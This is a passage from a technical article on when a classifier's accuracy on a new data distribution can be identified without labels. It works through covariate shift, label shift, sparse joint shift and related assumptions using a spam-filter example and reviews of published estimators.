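A common alternative is to pool the two samples and train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equally large samples, an email with a link comes from the target with probability 0.84/(0.84 + 0.60), or 58%. The weight is the odds, 1.4 to 1. This avoids estimating the densities but still relies on the second classifier being right. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* that parametric estimates of the ratio can be biased if the model is wrong, while conventional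 non-parametric ones need data that grow very fast with the number of variables (the curse of dimensionality). They propose building the ratio from projections of the data to reduce that trade-off. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with ratios that have no upper limit.

No estimator can remove the difficulty in general. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and gave it very favourable conditions. Covariate shift holds. No importance weight exceeds 2. The learner also knows a very simple class of classifiers, with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of only 1, and knows that one of them makes no mistakes on the target. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the two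 samples together number fewer than

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below one half. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the theorem in this form. With ε and δ both 0.1, an input made of 40 yes-or-no features requires about 810,000 examples, and one made of 60 requires about 830 million.

The problem arises because the learner doesn't know each input's weight, and in a large enough domain almost no input appears twice. Large weights can't be the cause, since none exceeds 2.

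The theorem is about learning a classifier, but a similar construction works for estimating the accuracy of a fixed one. Suppose every combination of 40 yes-or-no features is equally common on the old server, and a filter is right on a random half of them and wrong on the rest. The new server receives combinations from only one of these halves. Both conditions hold in either case, and with unlimited data we could tell whether the accuracy was 100% or 0%. With finite data, we can tell the cases apart only if some combination appears in both the labelled and the unlabelled sample. With 100,000 labelled emails and a million unlabelled ones, the expected number of matches is 0.09.

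Real emails are more orderly than this, because similar emails tend to have the same label. Ben-David shows that copying the label of the nearest source example has bounded error if class boundaries mostly pass through sparsely populated regions and the weights are bounded. But one term in the error bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), for m labelled examples in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 2,048 times as many examples. In some settings, though, Ben-David and Urner nearly match their lower bound with samples that are mostly unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

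### When source labels are missing too

Everything above assumed a fully labelled source. Ulichney and Coston instead let the chance of seeing a source label depend on x, as when doctors order a test only for some patients. Besides covariate shift, they assume three conditions. Among source cases with the same x, whether we see the label must be unrelated to what the label is. For every x in the source, the chance of seeing the label must be above a fixed minimum. Finally, the importance weights must stay below a fixed limit, which is stricter than overlap.

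Let D be 1 if a source label is observed and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability that it is observed for input x. They prove that

target risk = E_s[ w(x) · (D / π(x)) · loss ]

The second factor lets each labelled case represent similar unlabelled ones. Suppose users of the old mail server labelled 20% of emails with links and 60% of the rest, and the filter is right on 83.3% of the labelled emails. Dividing the weights by the labelled shares gives 1.4/0.2 = 7 for emails with links and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for the others, which brings the weighted accuracy back to 77%. This correction would fail if users labelled mainly the emails that annoyed them, because the chance of a label would then depend on the label itself.

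The estimator combines weights with a model of the loss. It fits the model to the labelled source cases, averages the predicted loss over the target inputs, and corrects that average using the weighted prediction errors on the source cases. The remaining bias depends mainly on products of errors in the loss model and errors in the weights, so moderate errors in both cause limited bias.

They tested it on eICU, a database of over 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital, using 26 patient and admission variables, and estimated its mean absolute error at three hospitals with different patient populations. The outcomes were simulated, with higher risk for older patients, and only about 30% of source labels were visible. Across eight settings, with 20 runs each, they made older patients' labels progressively less likely to be visible.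 Their estimator had the least bias at all three shifted hospitals, but its advantage in total error was less clear. Correcting for covariate shift alone did about as well at one hospital, as did correcting for missing labels alone at another, and the uncertainty at the third was too large to tell which method was best.

The simulated outcomes followed the same formula at every hospital, so covariate shift held by construction. The experiment therefore tests how well the method estimates the risk, but provides little evidence about whether real hospitals satisfy the assumption. In a separate simulation, Ulichney and Coston made p(y|x) differ between source and target, and every estimator they tried became more biased as the difference grew.

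They also applied the method to four real laboratory outcomes. For one, a raised level of a protein that indicates heart strain, the uncorrected source figure for the model's error was well below their estimate at two of the hospitals. Patients who never had the test have no recorded outcome, so nobody can check which figure was closer to the true error.

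## What must hold for accuracy to be identifiable under label shift?

Under label shift, 90% of spam and 30% of ordinary email still contain links on the new mail server, and only the share of spam, q, can change. Links then appear in 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q of all email. We observe links in 84% of email, so q is 0.9. The link filter correctly classifies 90% of spam and 70% of ordinary email, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

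Assuming covariate shift gave an accuracy of 77% from the same data, 11 points lower than under label shift, because the extra links mean different things under the two assumptions. Under covariate shift, an email with a link is still spam 75% of the time, and spam makes up 65% of the new server's email. Under label shift, the extra links come from extra spam, and an email with a link is spam 0.81/0.84 = 96% of the time. A filter that flagged everything would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for this one.

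The same steps work for any number of classes. Let C_ij be the probability that the classifier predicts class i when the true class is j. These probabilities form the confusion matrix, which we can estimate from labelled source data. The classifier's answer depends only on x, so if p(x|y) stays the same, the whole matrix carries over to the target. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove a version of this for any score computed from the inputs. Let μ_i be the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class i, and q_j the unknown frequency of class j. Then

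μ_i = Σⱼ C_ij · q_j, or μ = Cq

If C has an inverse, q = C⁻¹μ, and

accuracy = Σⱼ C_jj · q_j

We can also get this result by weighting source examples, as under covariate shift, except that the weight now depends on the label. Spam rises from 50% of email in the source to 90% in the target, so each spam email counts 1.8 times and each ordinary email 0.2 times. Misclassified spam makes up 5% of source email and misclassified ordinary email makes up 15%, so the target error is 1.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 12%.

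*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses these weights to estimate a classifier's calibration error on the target without target labels. In tests on image classifiers, the estimates improved with the true class frequencies, so some of the error came from estimating q.

### When the classes look alike

Suppose links appeared in 60% of spam and also in 60% of ordinary email. Then 60% of the new server's email would contain links whatever q was, and the filter's accuracy, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The two columns of C would be identical, so C would have no inverse.

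Label shift still narrows the range of possible accuracies, because overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each class. For the original filter, it must be between 70% and 90%, even without data from the new server. If a classifier is equally accurate on every class, its accuracy doesn't depend on q.

In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2026) states the condition for recovering q in terms of the inputs instead of the classifier. The class distributions p(x|y) must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, they only have to differ.

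With three classes, accuracy may not be identifiable even if every pair of classes differs. Suppose both servers also carry newsletters, labelled as a separate class, and 60% of newsletters contain a link. Twenty newsletters then contain 12 links on average, and so do ten spam emails plus ten ordinary ones. Someone who sees only links can't tell these two batches apart. But the filter never predicts "newsletter", so it classifies none of the first batch correctly, compared with 16 of the 20 emails in the second.

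A filter's accuracy can be identifiable even when its confusion matrix can't be used to recover q. If spam and ordinary email differ in how often the recipient knows the sender, a second classifier that uses the sender can recover q. We then combine q with the first filter's accuracy on each class to get its overall accuracy.

Lecestre states in Proposition 4.6 that a matrix of average probability scores, rather than yes-or-no answers, is invertible whenever the scores for the different classes are linearly independent. This is true for calibrated scores but not in general. For example, a spam filter might give every ordinary email a 50% chance of being spam, half of all spam a 20% chance and the other half 80%. The average score is then 50% in both classes, so the matrix has no inverse, even though the individual scores separate the classes perfectly.

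### Nearly identical classes magnify sampling error

With two classes, let TPR be the share of spam that the filter flags, FPR the share of ordinary email that it flags, and μ the share of target email that it flags. Then

q = (μ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Solving for q divides any sampling error in μ by the gap between TPR and FPR, which is 0.6 here. With 10,000 target emails, the standard error of μ, which is 84%, is 0.37 percentage points, so the standard error of q is 0.61 points. Since accuracy is 0.7 + 0.2q, its standard error from this source is 0.12 points.

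Now suppose links appear in 90% of spam and 85% of ordinary email. If 90% of the target is spam, the filter's accuracy is 82.5%. C still has an inverse, so the accuracy is identifiable, but the gap between the two rates is only 0.05. With 10,000 target emails, the standard error is 6.1 points for q and 4.6 points for accuracy. We would need about 1,400 times as many emails to match the precision we had with the original filter.

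Errors in the confusion matrix matter too. With 500 labelled emails of each kind, the estimated gap of 5 points has a standard error of about 2 points, so the number we divide by would be very uncertain. More target emails wouldn't reduce this error.

For more than two classes, Lecestre divides the classes into two sets and mixes the distributions within each set. Separation is the smallest total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the two mixtures, over all such divisions and mixtures. This distance is 0.6 for the original filter's input, 0.05 in the last example and zero in the newsletter example. The smaller the distance, the weaker Lecestre's guarantee on the estimated class frequencies.

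### Matrix inversion and maximum likelihood

In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed black box shift estimation, which solves μ = Cq using estimates of μ and C. The method requires an invertible confusion matrix, but it works even if the classifier's confidence scores are badly calibrated, because it uses only the classifier's answers. It can return impossible frequencies. For example, if 95% of the new server's emails had links, q would be 108%. In a large sample, that would mean label shift doesn't hold.

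Maximum likelihood uses the classifier's probabilities instead. Let f_j(x) be the probability that it gives to class j, and α_j the frequency of that class in the source. By Bayes' rule, f_j(x)/α_j is proportional to p(x|y=j) if f_j(x) is correct. The estimator chooses the class frequencies that make the observed target inputs most likely, by maximising

Σᵢ log( Σⱼ q_j · f_j(xᵢ) / α_j )

over all target inputs xᵢ. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave a simple procedure for this in 2002, based on the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the source frequencies, adjusts each input's class probabilities to match the current frequencies, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats. On the new mail server, the estimated share of spam goes from 50% to 65%, then 75%, then 80%, and eventually settles at 90%. The 65% is the share that covariate shift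 implies, because the first round uses the source probabilities unchanged.

The likelihood method can give the wrong accuracy if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose the filter assigns a 60% chance of spam to emails with links and 40% to the rest, when the true source figures are 75% and 12.5%. The likelihood is then highest at q = 100%, which gives an accuracy of 90% instead of the correct 88%. Matrix inversion still gives the right answer, because the filter flags the same emails as before.

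Lecestre proves that the likelihood estimate converges to the true class frequencies if the scores are linearly independent and strongly calibrated. Strong calibration means that among inputs that receive the same full list of class probabilities, each class occurs with its listed probability. With k classes and n target inputs, the error then shrinks at least as fast as √(k log(n/k)/n), up to a constant. If the scores are calibrated only for each class separately, the bound contains an extra error term that more data do not remove.

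Experiments don't clearly favour either likelihood or matrix inversion. Lecestre cites 2020 work by Alexandari and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues in which likelihood did better, but only with well-calibrated classifiers. Asiaee and Aryan found almost no difference when each group had at least 500 unlabelled inputs. Popordanoska and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the weights on a 100-class image dataset, and a regularised form of matrix inversion gave the best estimates of calibration error.

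Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the target average of any chosen function of input and label. A function that equals 1 when f(x) = y and 0 otherwise would give accuracy, though they don't test this case. They start from a rough guess at the ratios of target to source class frequencies, use it to estimate those ratios consistently, and then compute the average from that estimate. In large samples, no other regular estimator has a smaller variance, provided that the model of p_s(y|x) converges faster than n^(−1/4).

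They applied it to counting plankton in 329,832 unlabelled images from 2014, using 421,238 labelled images from 2013. They estimated 39,152 plankton, with a 95% confidence interval 433 wide. The interval from prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's predictions with labelled data, was 8,466 wide. But if plankton of the same class looked different in 2014 than in 2013, the true count could lie well outside the narrower interval.

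### Contamination and new classes

Real target data often include a few inputs that fit none of the source classes, such as corrupted messages. Let λ be their share of the target. If the classifier's source probabilities are exactly right, Lecestre shows that the likelihood estimate q̂ of the class frequencies among the remaining inputs satisfies

c · ( Σⱼ |q̂_j − q_j| )² ≤ λ + (k log(n/k) + ξ)/n

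with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ), where c depends on how distinct the classes are. The contaminating inputs can have any distribution. They do little extra harm while λ is small compared with k log(n/k)/n, which is about 0.17% for two classes and 10,000 target inputs. The constants in the proof run as high as 2.1 million, so the result shows how the error scales but doesn't give a usable error bar.

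It also gives no information about the classifier's accuracy on the contaminating inputs. If we know that at most 2% of the new server's emails are of some unfamiliar kind, those emails could still distort the estimate of q, and the filter could classify all or none of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is therefore between 86.1% and 88.8%.

Without a limit on the unfamiliar share, the range of possible accuracies is much wider. Suppose the new server also carries security alerts, a class the old one never had. The filter can only label email "spam" or "ordinary", so it is wrong about every alert. If there are no alerts and the email is 90% spam and 10% ordinary, 84% of it contains links and the filter's accuracy is 88%. If half of all email is alerts, 84% of which contain links, and the other half has the same mix of spam and ordinary email as before, the overall share of links is still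 84%, but the accuracy is 44%. Other mixtures with the same share of links give every accuracy from 0 to 88%.

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. Given any target distribution that fits the data, we can multiply the frequency of every known class by the same number between 0 and 1 and assign the removed inputs to the new class. This changes the class frequencies but not the distribution of inputs. It works for any kind of input because nothing restricts what the new class looks like.

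One possible restriction is that a known class has an anchor set, a set of inputs that occurs in that class but never in the new one. Suppose that 30% of ordinary emails on the old server quoted an earlier message from the recipient, that 20% of spam contained a blocklisted address, and that neither feature occurs in any other class. If 3% of emails on the new server contain such a quote and 9% contain a blocklisted address, then 0.03/0.3 = 10% are ordinary and 0.09/0.2 = 45% are spam. The remaining 45% are alerts, and the filter's accuracy is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 47.5%. We can use old labelled emails to check that spam never quotes the recipient, but not that alerts never do, because those emails include no alerts.

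Irreducibility is a weaker condition, requiring that no class's distribution be a mixture that includes any other class. Two bell curves of equal width with different centres have no anchor set, because both classes occur everywhere. They still satisfy irreducibility, because far out in a tail the density of one class becomes negligible compared with the other's. Estimating class frequencies from such rare inputs is difficult, and Liu and colleagues describe the original estimator based on this condition as computationally infeasible.

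They propose assuming instead that the density of every class, including the new one, is a common baseline density multiplied by exp(a + b·φ(x)). The analyst chooses the features φ(x), while a and b are unknown and differ between classes. This assumption allows classes to overlap, but it only helps if the inputs are detailed enough that the formula can't fit every possible new class. With a single yes-or-no input, such as whether an email has a link, the formula fits any new class, so the filter's accuracy could still be anywhere from 0 to 88%.

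Liu and colleagues tested the model on phones sorted into four price ranges, with the most expensive range missing from the labelled data. The true target shares were 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, and their estimates were 20.7%, 18.8%, 19.1% and 41.4%. An earlier method that relies on separable classes gave 11.2%, 13.3%, 36.8% and 38.8%. Liu and colleagues created the source and target data by splitting one dataset, so label shift held for the known classes by design. The result therefore supports only their treatment of the missing class.

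### When class frequencies shift differently in each group

Label shift can hold within each of several groups but fail when we pool them. Suppose half of the old server's email went to business accounts and half to personal ones, and half of the email in each group was spam. Links appeared in 90% of spam in both groups, but in 50% of ordinary business email and 10% of ordinary personal email. Pooling the groups gives the familiar figures of 90% for spam and 30% for ordinary email.

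On the new server, half of the email again goes to each group. Links appear in 80% of business email and 88% of personal email, so the overall share is still 84%. Solving each group separately gives:

| | Business | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emails with links | 0.5 + 0.4q = 80% | 0.1 + 0.8q = 88% |
| Share of spam, q | 75% | 97.5% |
| Filter's accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The overall accuracy is 85%, not the 88% we get by ignoring the groups. The pooled calculation is wrong because most of the remaining ordinary email is now business email, which has more links, so links appear in 46% of ordinary email instead of 30%. An omitted variable caused the same kind of problem under covariate shift.

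Asiaee and Aryan prove the general formula for two classes:

target error = Σ_g p_t(g) · [ q_g(1 − TPR_g) + (1 − q_g)FPR_g ]

Here g is the group, and q_g is the frequency of the positive class (spam, in the example) within it. They assume that p(x|y, g) stays the same and that we know each target input's group. Their identifiability theorem also relies on unlabelled data to determine q_g, but omits the condition this requires, which is that the two classes have different input distributions within every group. Their finite-sample theorem, which concerns differences between groups in the share of positive predictions, does include such a condition, requiring TPR to exceed FPR by at least a fixed κ in each group. The part of the error that comes from having only m unlabelled inputs in a group then scales as 1/(κ√m).

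In the simulations, the difference in error rates between two groups stayed at about 0.03 however much the class frequencies shifted, while the difference in the share of positive predictions rose from near zero to more than 0.2. This matches the theory, but the data were generated to satisfy its assumption. Estimated target error was also not compared with actual target error, so the experiments don't show how accurate the label-free estimate is.

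A class can also be missing from the labelled data for only one group. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelled bird photographs that include waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on water. This is easier than a completely new class because the classifier can at least predict the right class.

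Suppose that personal accounts on the old server received no spam, and that we know from elsewhere that 10% of personal email on the new server is ordinary. A tenth of that ordinary email has links, which is 1% of personal email. Another 87% of personal email has links and must be spam, so the filter is right about that 87% and about the 9% that is ordinary and has no link. Its accuracy on personal accounts is therefore 96%, even though we have never seen a labelled example of personal spam. Without the 10% figure, the accuracy could be anywhere from 88% to almost 99%. To narrow that down, Ying and colleagues need an anchor set within the group, such as a kind of ordinary personal email that spam never resembles.

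## What if inputs and labels shift together?

When business and personal accounts received different shares of spam, neither covariate shift nor label shift held for the mail server as a whole. Label shift did hold within each type of account, so the link filter's accuracy could be calculated as 85%. Chen and colleagues generalize this situation in a model called sparse joint shift. Their problem is harder, because the analyst doesn't know which feature (here, the type of account) is shifting along with the label.

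Suppose the input has d features. Under m-sparse joint shift, there is a set I of at most m features for which

p_t(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_s(x_rest | x_I, y)

where x_I stands for the features in I and x_rest for all the others. The label and the features in I can change together in any way, but the other features must keep their old distribution given those. For example, a cancer model might move to a country with more young patients and more cancer among the old, while the rest of the health record still depends on age and diagnosis as before.

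This is label shift when m = 0. If m = d, nothing has to stay fixed, so the accuracy could be anything. Covariate shift is a special case only when changes in a few features drive it.

### Which feature shifted?

Suppose the old server is the one with business and personal accounts, and the emails on the new server divide up as follows.

| | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 56% | 7% |
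| Personal | 28% | 9% |

As before, 84% of emails have links. If account type is the shifting feature, links still appear in 90% of spam, 50% of ordinary business email and 10% of ordinary personal email. Solving for the spam rate in each group separately then gives 97% in business accounts and 82% in personal ones, for an accuracy of 89.3%.

But the shifting feature could also be the link. In that case, the mix of account types stays fixed for each combination of link and label. On the old server, business accounts received half of the spam with links and five sixths of the ordinary email with links. On the new server, they receive two thirds of all email with links, so half of the email with links must be spam. By the same calculation, 56% of the email without links is spam, so the filter's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.4375 = 49%.

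Both explanations involve only one shifting feature and fit the table exactly, so we need a third feature to choose between them. Suppose that recipients know the sender of 10% of spam and 60% of ordinary email, regardless of account type or link, and that these rates stay the same under both explanations. Without labels, we can still observe how often recipients know the sender of a business email with a link. That share would be about 11% if account type shifted, because 98% of these emails would be spam, and about 41% if the link did, because 37.5% would be spam.

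Chen and colleagues' identifiability theorem generalises this reasoning. It compares the true set I with any rival set J of at most m features. When the values of all features in either set are fixed, the remaining features have one source distribution for each class. If these distributions are always linearly independent, only one target distribution fits both the observed inputs and m-sparse joint shift. This is because, under either I or J, the target inputs are a mixture of the same class distributions, and linear independence allows only one set of mixing weights.

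The two sets can contain 2m features between them. Chen and colleagues point out that if m is more than half of d, there may be no features left to tell the classes apart. The same can happen when m is exactly half of d, as the table shows with d = 2 and m = 1. An analyst can check linear independence on labelled source data by trying every pair of sets, but the limit m is an assumption about the target.

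### When the shifting features are known

The problem is much easier if we know which features shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) gives the example of an infection test whose error rates change overall but stay the same within each age group and gender. We can split both datasets into these groups, or strata, and apply the confusion-matrix method to each, as we did for the two account types.

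Tasche (2023) proves in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it also holds for any larger set that contains them. Adding features to I is therefore cautious, but it leaves fewer features to tell the classes apart within each stratum. For two classes, the remaining features must add some information about the label in every stratum, just as the two classes had to differ within every group under label shift. Tasche's Lemma 4.8 requires only that they add some information overall, which is not enough.

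Sparse joint shift and covariate shift sometimes give the same accuracy estimate. Suppose business accounts make up 80% of the new server's email, up from 50%, but 70% of business email and 50% of personal email still contain links. Both assumptions then give an accuracy of 74%. Tasche shows that if the distribution of inputs within each stratum is unchanged and the remaining features separate the classes, the two assumptions are either both true or both false. Unlabelled data can confirm that the distribution within each stratum is unchanged, but not that either assumption is true.

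### Estimating a sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues' estimator, SEES, looks for importance weights that depend only on the label and a few features, and that make the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. It then applies these weights to the classifier's source errors.

SEES-d is the version for discrete features. For each candidate set of m features, it uses linear regression to find the weights that best match the frequencies of small combinations of features and classifier predictions between the two datasets. It keeps the candidate set with the closest match. SEES-c, for continuous features, builds the weights from simple functions chosen in advance and uses a penalty to favour solutions with few features.

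Chen and colleagues prove that, given a large enough sample, SEES-d finds the shifted features with high probability if exactly m features shift, the weights are bounded and the classifier's predictions help separate the classes. They also state that the error in the weights shrinks like 1/√n, but their proof gives this rate for the squared error, which guarantees only n^(−1/4) for the error itself.

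One experiment used Israeli COVID-19 test records, with equal numbers of younger and older people. In the source, 40% of each age group tested positive. In the target, 50% of the younger group and 80% of the older group did. The mix of ages didn't change, but the distributions of most other features did, so comparing features one at a time would have suggested those features instead of age. SEES-d correctly selected age. The true change in accuracy was 15.5 percentage points, and the estimates were 16.7 from SEES-d, 18.4 from SEES-c, 26.3 from a label-shift method and 1.6 from a covariate-shift method.

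SEES-d's estimate was less stable than this suggests. Over 200 repetitions, its estimated change had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 for SEES-c, so a single run could easily miss by much more than 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues report SEES-d's spread as a variance of 0.0033, which they call small.

In another simulation, three of seven features shifted, and setting m anywhere from 2 to 5 made little difference to the error. The identifiability theorem gives no guarantee for 4 or 5, so those settings might lead to larger errors under other shifts.

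Chen and colleagues designed these shifts to satisfy their assumption. They also tested SEES on US census data, training a model on one state or year and estimating its accuracy on another. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, four states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
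| Income, four states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, three years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

This is better evidence because nobody designed these shifts to suit the method. SEES-c had the smallest error on all three tasks. On the insurance data, its error was 66% lower than the covariate-shift method's, which is the paper's headline figure, and 19% lower than the label-shift method's. SEES-d did slightly worse than the label-shift method there.

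Tasche doubts that either version chooses the shifting features reliably. SEES-c selects features that give a closer match to the target inputs, but a close match doesn't show that the assumed shift is correct. Covariate shift, for example, can match any target inputs exactly if overlap holds. SEES-d scores each candidate set of features on a different collection of feature combinations, so if the shift isn't exactly sparse, the scores aren't comparable and the set with the best score may not give the best match to the full inputs.

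Sparse joint shift that holds for one set of features also holds for larger sets containing it, so Tasche suggests that a search could consider only sets that leave out a single feature. This would simplify the search, but the omitted feature would have to separate the classes by itself.

### Factorizable joint shift

Another proposal seems to add very little to the two simple shifts. He, Yang and Wang suggested in 2021 that the joint importance weight might be a product of two functions:

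p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

This is covariate shift if v is constant and label shift if u is constant. With two classes, the only parameter added to covariate shift is the ratio r = v(1)/v(0). For every input, the odds of class 1 are r times what they were in the source.

Even this is enough to make the accuracy unidentifiable. Whatever v is, we can set

u(x) = [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] / Σ_y v(y) · p_s(y|x)

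and match the target inputs exactly. On the original mail server, the source odds of spam were 3 to 1 for emails with links and 1 to 7 for the rest. All the following possibilities therefore fit a new server with links in 84% of its email:

| r | Share of spam | Link filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 35% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 65% | 77% |
| 9 (label shift) | 90% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% |

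Over all values of r, the accuracy ranges from just above 16% to 88.2%. More detailed inputs wouldn't determine r, because u(x) can be chosen to fit them. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) proves that with two classes, every class frequency strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same target inputs if no input determines its label with certainty in the source.

With two classes, knowing the class frequency is enough to determine the accuracy. If 80% of the new server's email is spam, r is about 2.9 and the filter's accuracy is 86.6%. Without assuming factorizable joint shift, the accuracy could be anywhere between 64% and 96% for the same spam frequency.

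He et al. proposed joint importance aligning to estimate u and v, with one version that needs no target labels. Tasche argues that this version implicitly assumes covariate shift. He et al. recommended grouping the inputs into discrete cells to keep the method from returning a covariate shift solution, but Tasche notes that they didn't explain why this should work. Since every r fits the inputs equally well, any single answer must come from a choice built into the method.

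### Exponential-tilt shift

A more flexible option is to let the importance weight depend on x and y together, but only through a formula with a few unknown coefficients. In 2023, Maity and colleagues proposed a method for classification that uses exponential tilts, in which the weight is

exp(β · φ(x, y)) / Z

The analyst chooses the features φ, the coefficients β are unknown, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Each β implies a distribution of target inputs, and the method picks the β whose distribution best matches the observed inputs. Choi (2026) applies this method to prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* and works out when the match determines the weights.

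In Choi's example, the input consists of two numbers, u and v, spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the source. The outcome is also a number, but only its sign matters for the shift, so we can treat the sign as a label y equal to +1 or −1. In the source, the log odds of a positive label are −2 + 3v and don't depend on u. The logarithm of the weight is, up to a constant,

au + (b + cv)y

Choi proves that the coefficients (a, b, c) = (1, 1.2, 0) and (1, 0.8, −3) give exactly the same target inputs. But when v = 0.5, the probability of a positive label is 87% with one set of coefficients and 13% with the other. At every input, the two probabilities of a positive label add up to 100%, so a classifier that is right 70% of the time on one target is right 30% of the time on the other. For example, the best classifier for the source, which predicts a positive label when v is above 2/3, is 82% accurate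 on the source, 58% on one target and 42% on the other.

The ambiguity disappears if we replace cv with cu, so that the label's part of the shift may depend on u but not on v. The weight then depends only on u and the label, so the distribution of v given u and the label doesn't change. This is a sparse joint shift in which u is known to be the shifting feature. Choi shows that the inputs then determine a, b and c, provided that the source probability of a positive label varies with v. If that probability doesn't vary with v and c is fixed at zero, the target inputs contain no information about b.

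Identifiability doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a finite sample. In simulations with c fixed at zero, Choi estimated the weights from 2,000 labelled source examples and 5,000 target inputs. Reducing v's effect on the log odds of the label to a quarter of its original size raised the average total variation distance between the estimated and true target distributions from 0.046 to 0.315. The error in an accuracy computed from the estimated target can't exceed this distance, but 31.5 percentage points is a loose bound. A simpler estimator designed for this particular shift reduced the distance to 0.082, so much of the error came from the method.

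The formula also has to include the right terms. When the true shift contained the cu term, leaving it out raised the average distance from 0.041 to 0.384. But adding every plausible term isn't safe either, because adding cv brings back the ambiguity. Choi concludes that a good match to the target inputs can't justify leaving that term out.

### What has to stay fixed

We can see the effect of each extra freedom by counting unknowns. With account type and link as features, there are four kinds of email. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the unlabelled data give three independent numbers. Splitting each kind into spam and ordinary email makes eight shares, and seven of them can vary independently. For the unlabelled data to determine all the shares, an assumption has to reduce those seven unknowns to three or fewer.

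| Assumption | What stays fixed | Unknowns | Is every classifier's accuracy identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7 | No |
| Factorizable joint shift | How the odds of spam compare between kinds of email | 4 | No |
| Sparse joint shift in account type | How common links are in each class, for each account type | 3 | Yes |
| Covariate shift | The share of spam in each kind of email | 3 | Yes |
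| Label shift | The mix of kinds of email within each class | 1 | Yes |

Factorizable joint shift leaves one more unknown than the unlabeled data can determine, so the accuracy becomes identifiable once the overall share of spam is also known. Sparse joint shift has few enough unknowns if account type is known to be the feature that shifts. If the shifting feature might be the link instead, two different accuracies can fit the same data, as 89.3% and 49% did.

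Limiting the number of unknowns isn't always enough to identify them. Choi's inputs can take infinitely many values and the formula has only three coefficients, yet two sets of coefficients fit equally well. The features that stay fixed must also distinguish the possible labellings. Tasche describes finding suitable features without guidance from theory as an open problem.

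## Do invariant features or a causal diagram make accuracy identifiable?

Suppose we already know a feature h(x) that carries all the information the input x has about the label y. For example, h(x) could be whether an email contains a link, if the rest of the email doesn't further help tell whether it is spam. Garg and colleagues point out that the covariate-shift and label-shift methods then extend to h(x) in place of x. Generalised covariate shift means that p(y|h(x)) is the same in source and target, and generalised label shift means that p(h(x)|y) is.

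This makes overlap much easier to satisfy, because only the values of h(x) have to occur in the source. In the earlier example, 20% of the new server's email contained a QR code and no old email did, so the link filter's accuracy could be anywhere from 61.6% to 81.6%. Now suppose that a QR code gives no further information about the label once we know whether the email has a link, and that half of the QR-code emails have one. The filter is then right about 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 81% of the QR-code emails, and its overall accuracy is about 78%. Under generalised label shift, spammers could rewrite their messages completely and the filter's accuracy would still be 88%, as long as 90% of spam and 30% of ordinary email still contained links.

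Classifiers that use other parts of the input need some care. Under generalised covariate shift, the correct formula is

accuracy = Σₓ p_t(x) · p_s(y = f(x) | h(x))

Garg and colleagues instead base the importance weights on h(x), which is only safe if f uses nothing but h(x). Suppose a filter flags emails with subject lines in capitals, and 75% of emails with links are spam whatever the subject line looks like. If half of the emails with links had subject lines in capitals on the old server, the filter was right about 50% of them. If all of them do on the new server, the filter flags them all and is right about 75%. Weighting by links alone would still give an accuracy of 50% on these emails.

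### When the rest of the input also matters

Often we can defend only the weaker claim that p(y|h(x)) stays the same, while other features also carry information about the label. We can then still identify the accuracy of any classifier that uses only h(x), but usually not that of other classifiers.

Suppose 80% of emails from strangers are spam on both the old server and the new one. A filter that flags all of these emails classifies 80% of them correctly. Another filter flags only emails with attachments, and half of the strangers' emails on the new server have one. Its accuracy on the strangers' emails can be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If every email with an attachment is spam, then 60% of those without one are also spam, and the filter's accuracy is 50% + 20% = 70%. If every email without an attachment is spam, then 60% of those with one are also spam, and its accuracy is only 30%. How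 well attachments predicted spam on the old server doesn't narrow this range, because we haven't assumed that this relation stays the same.

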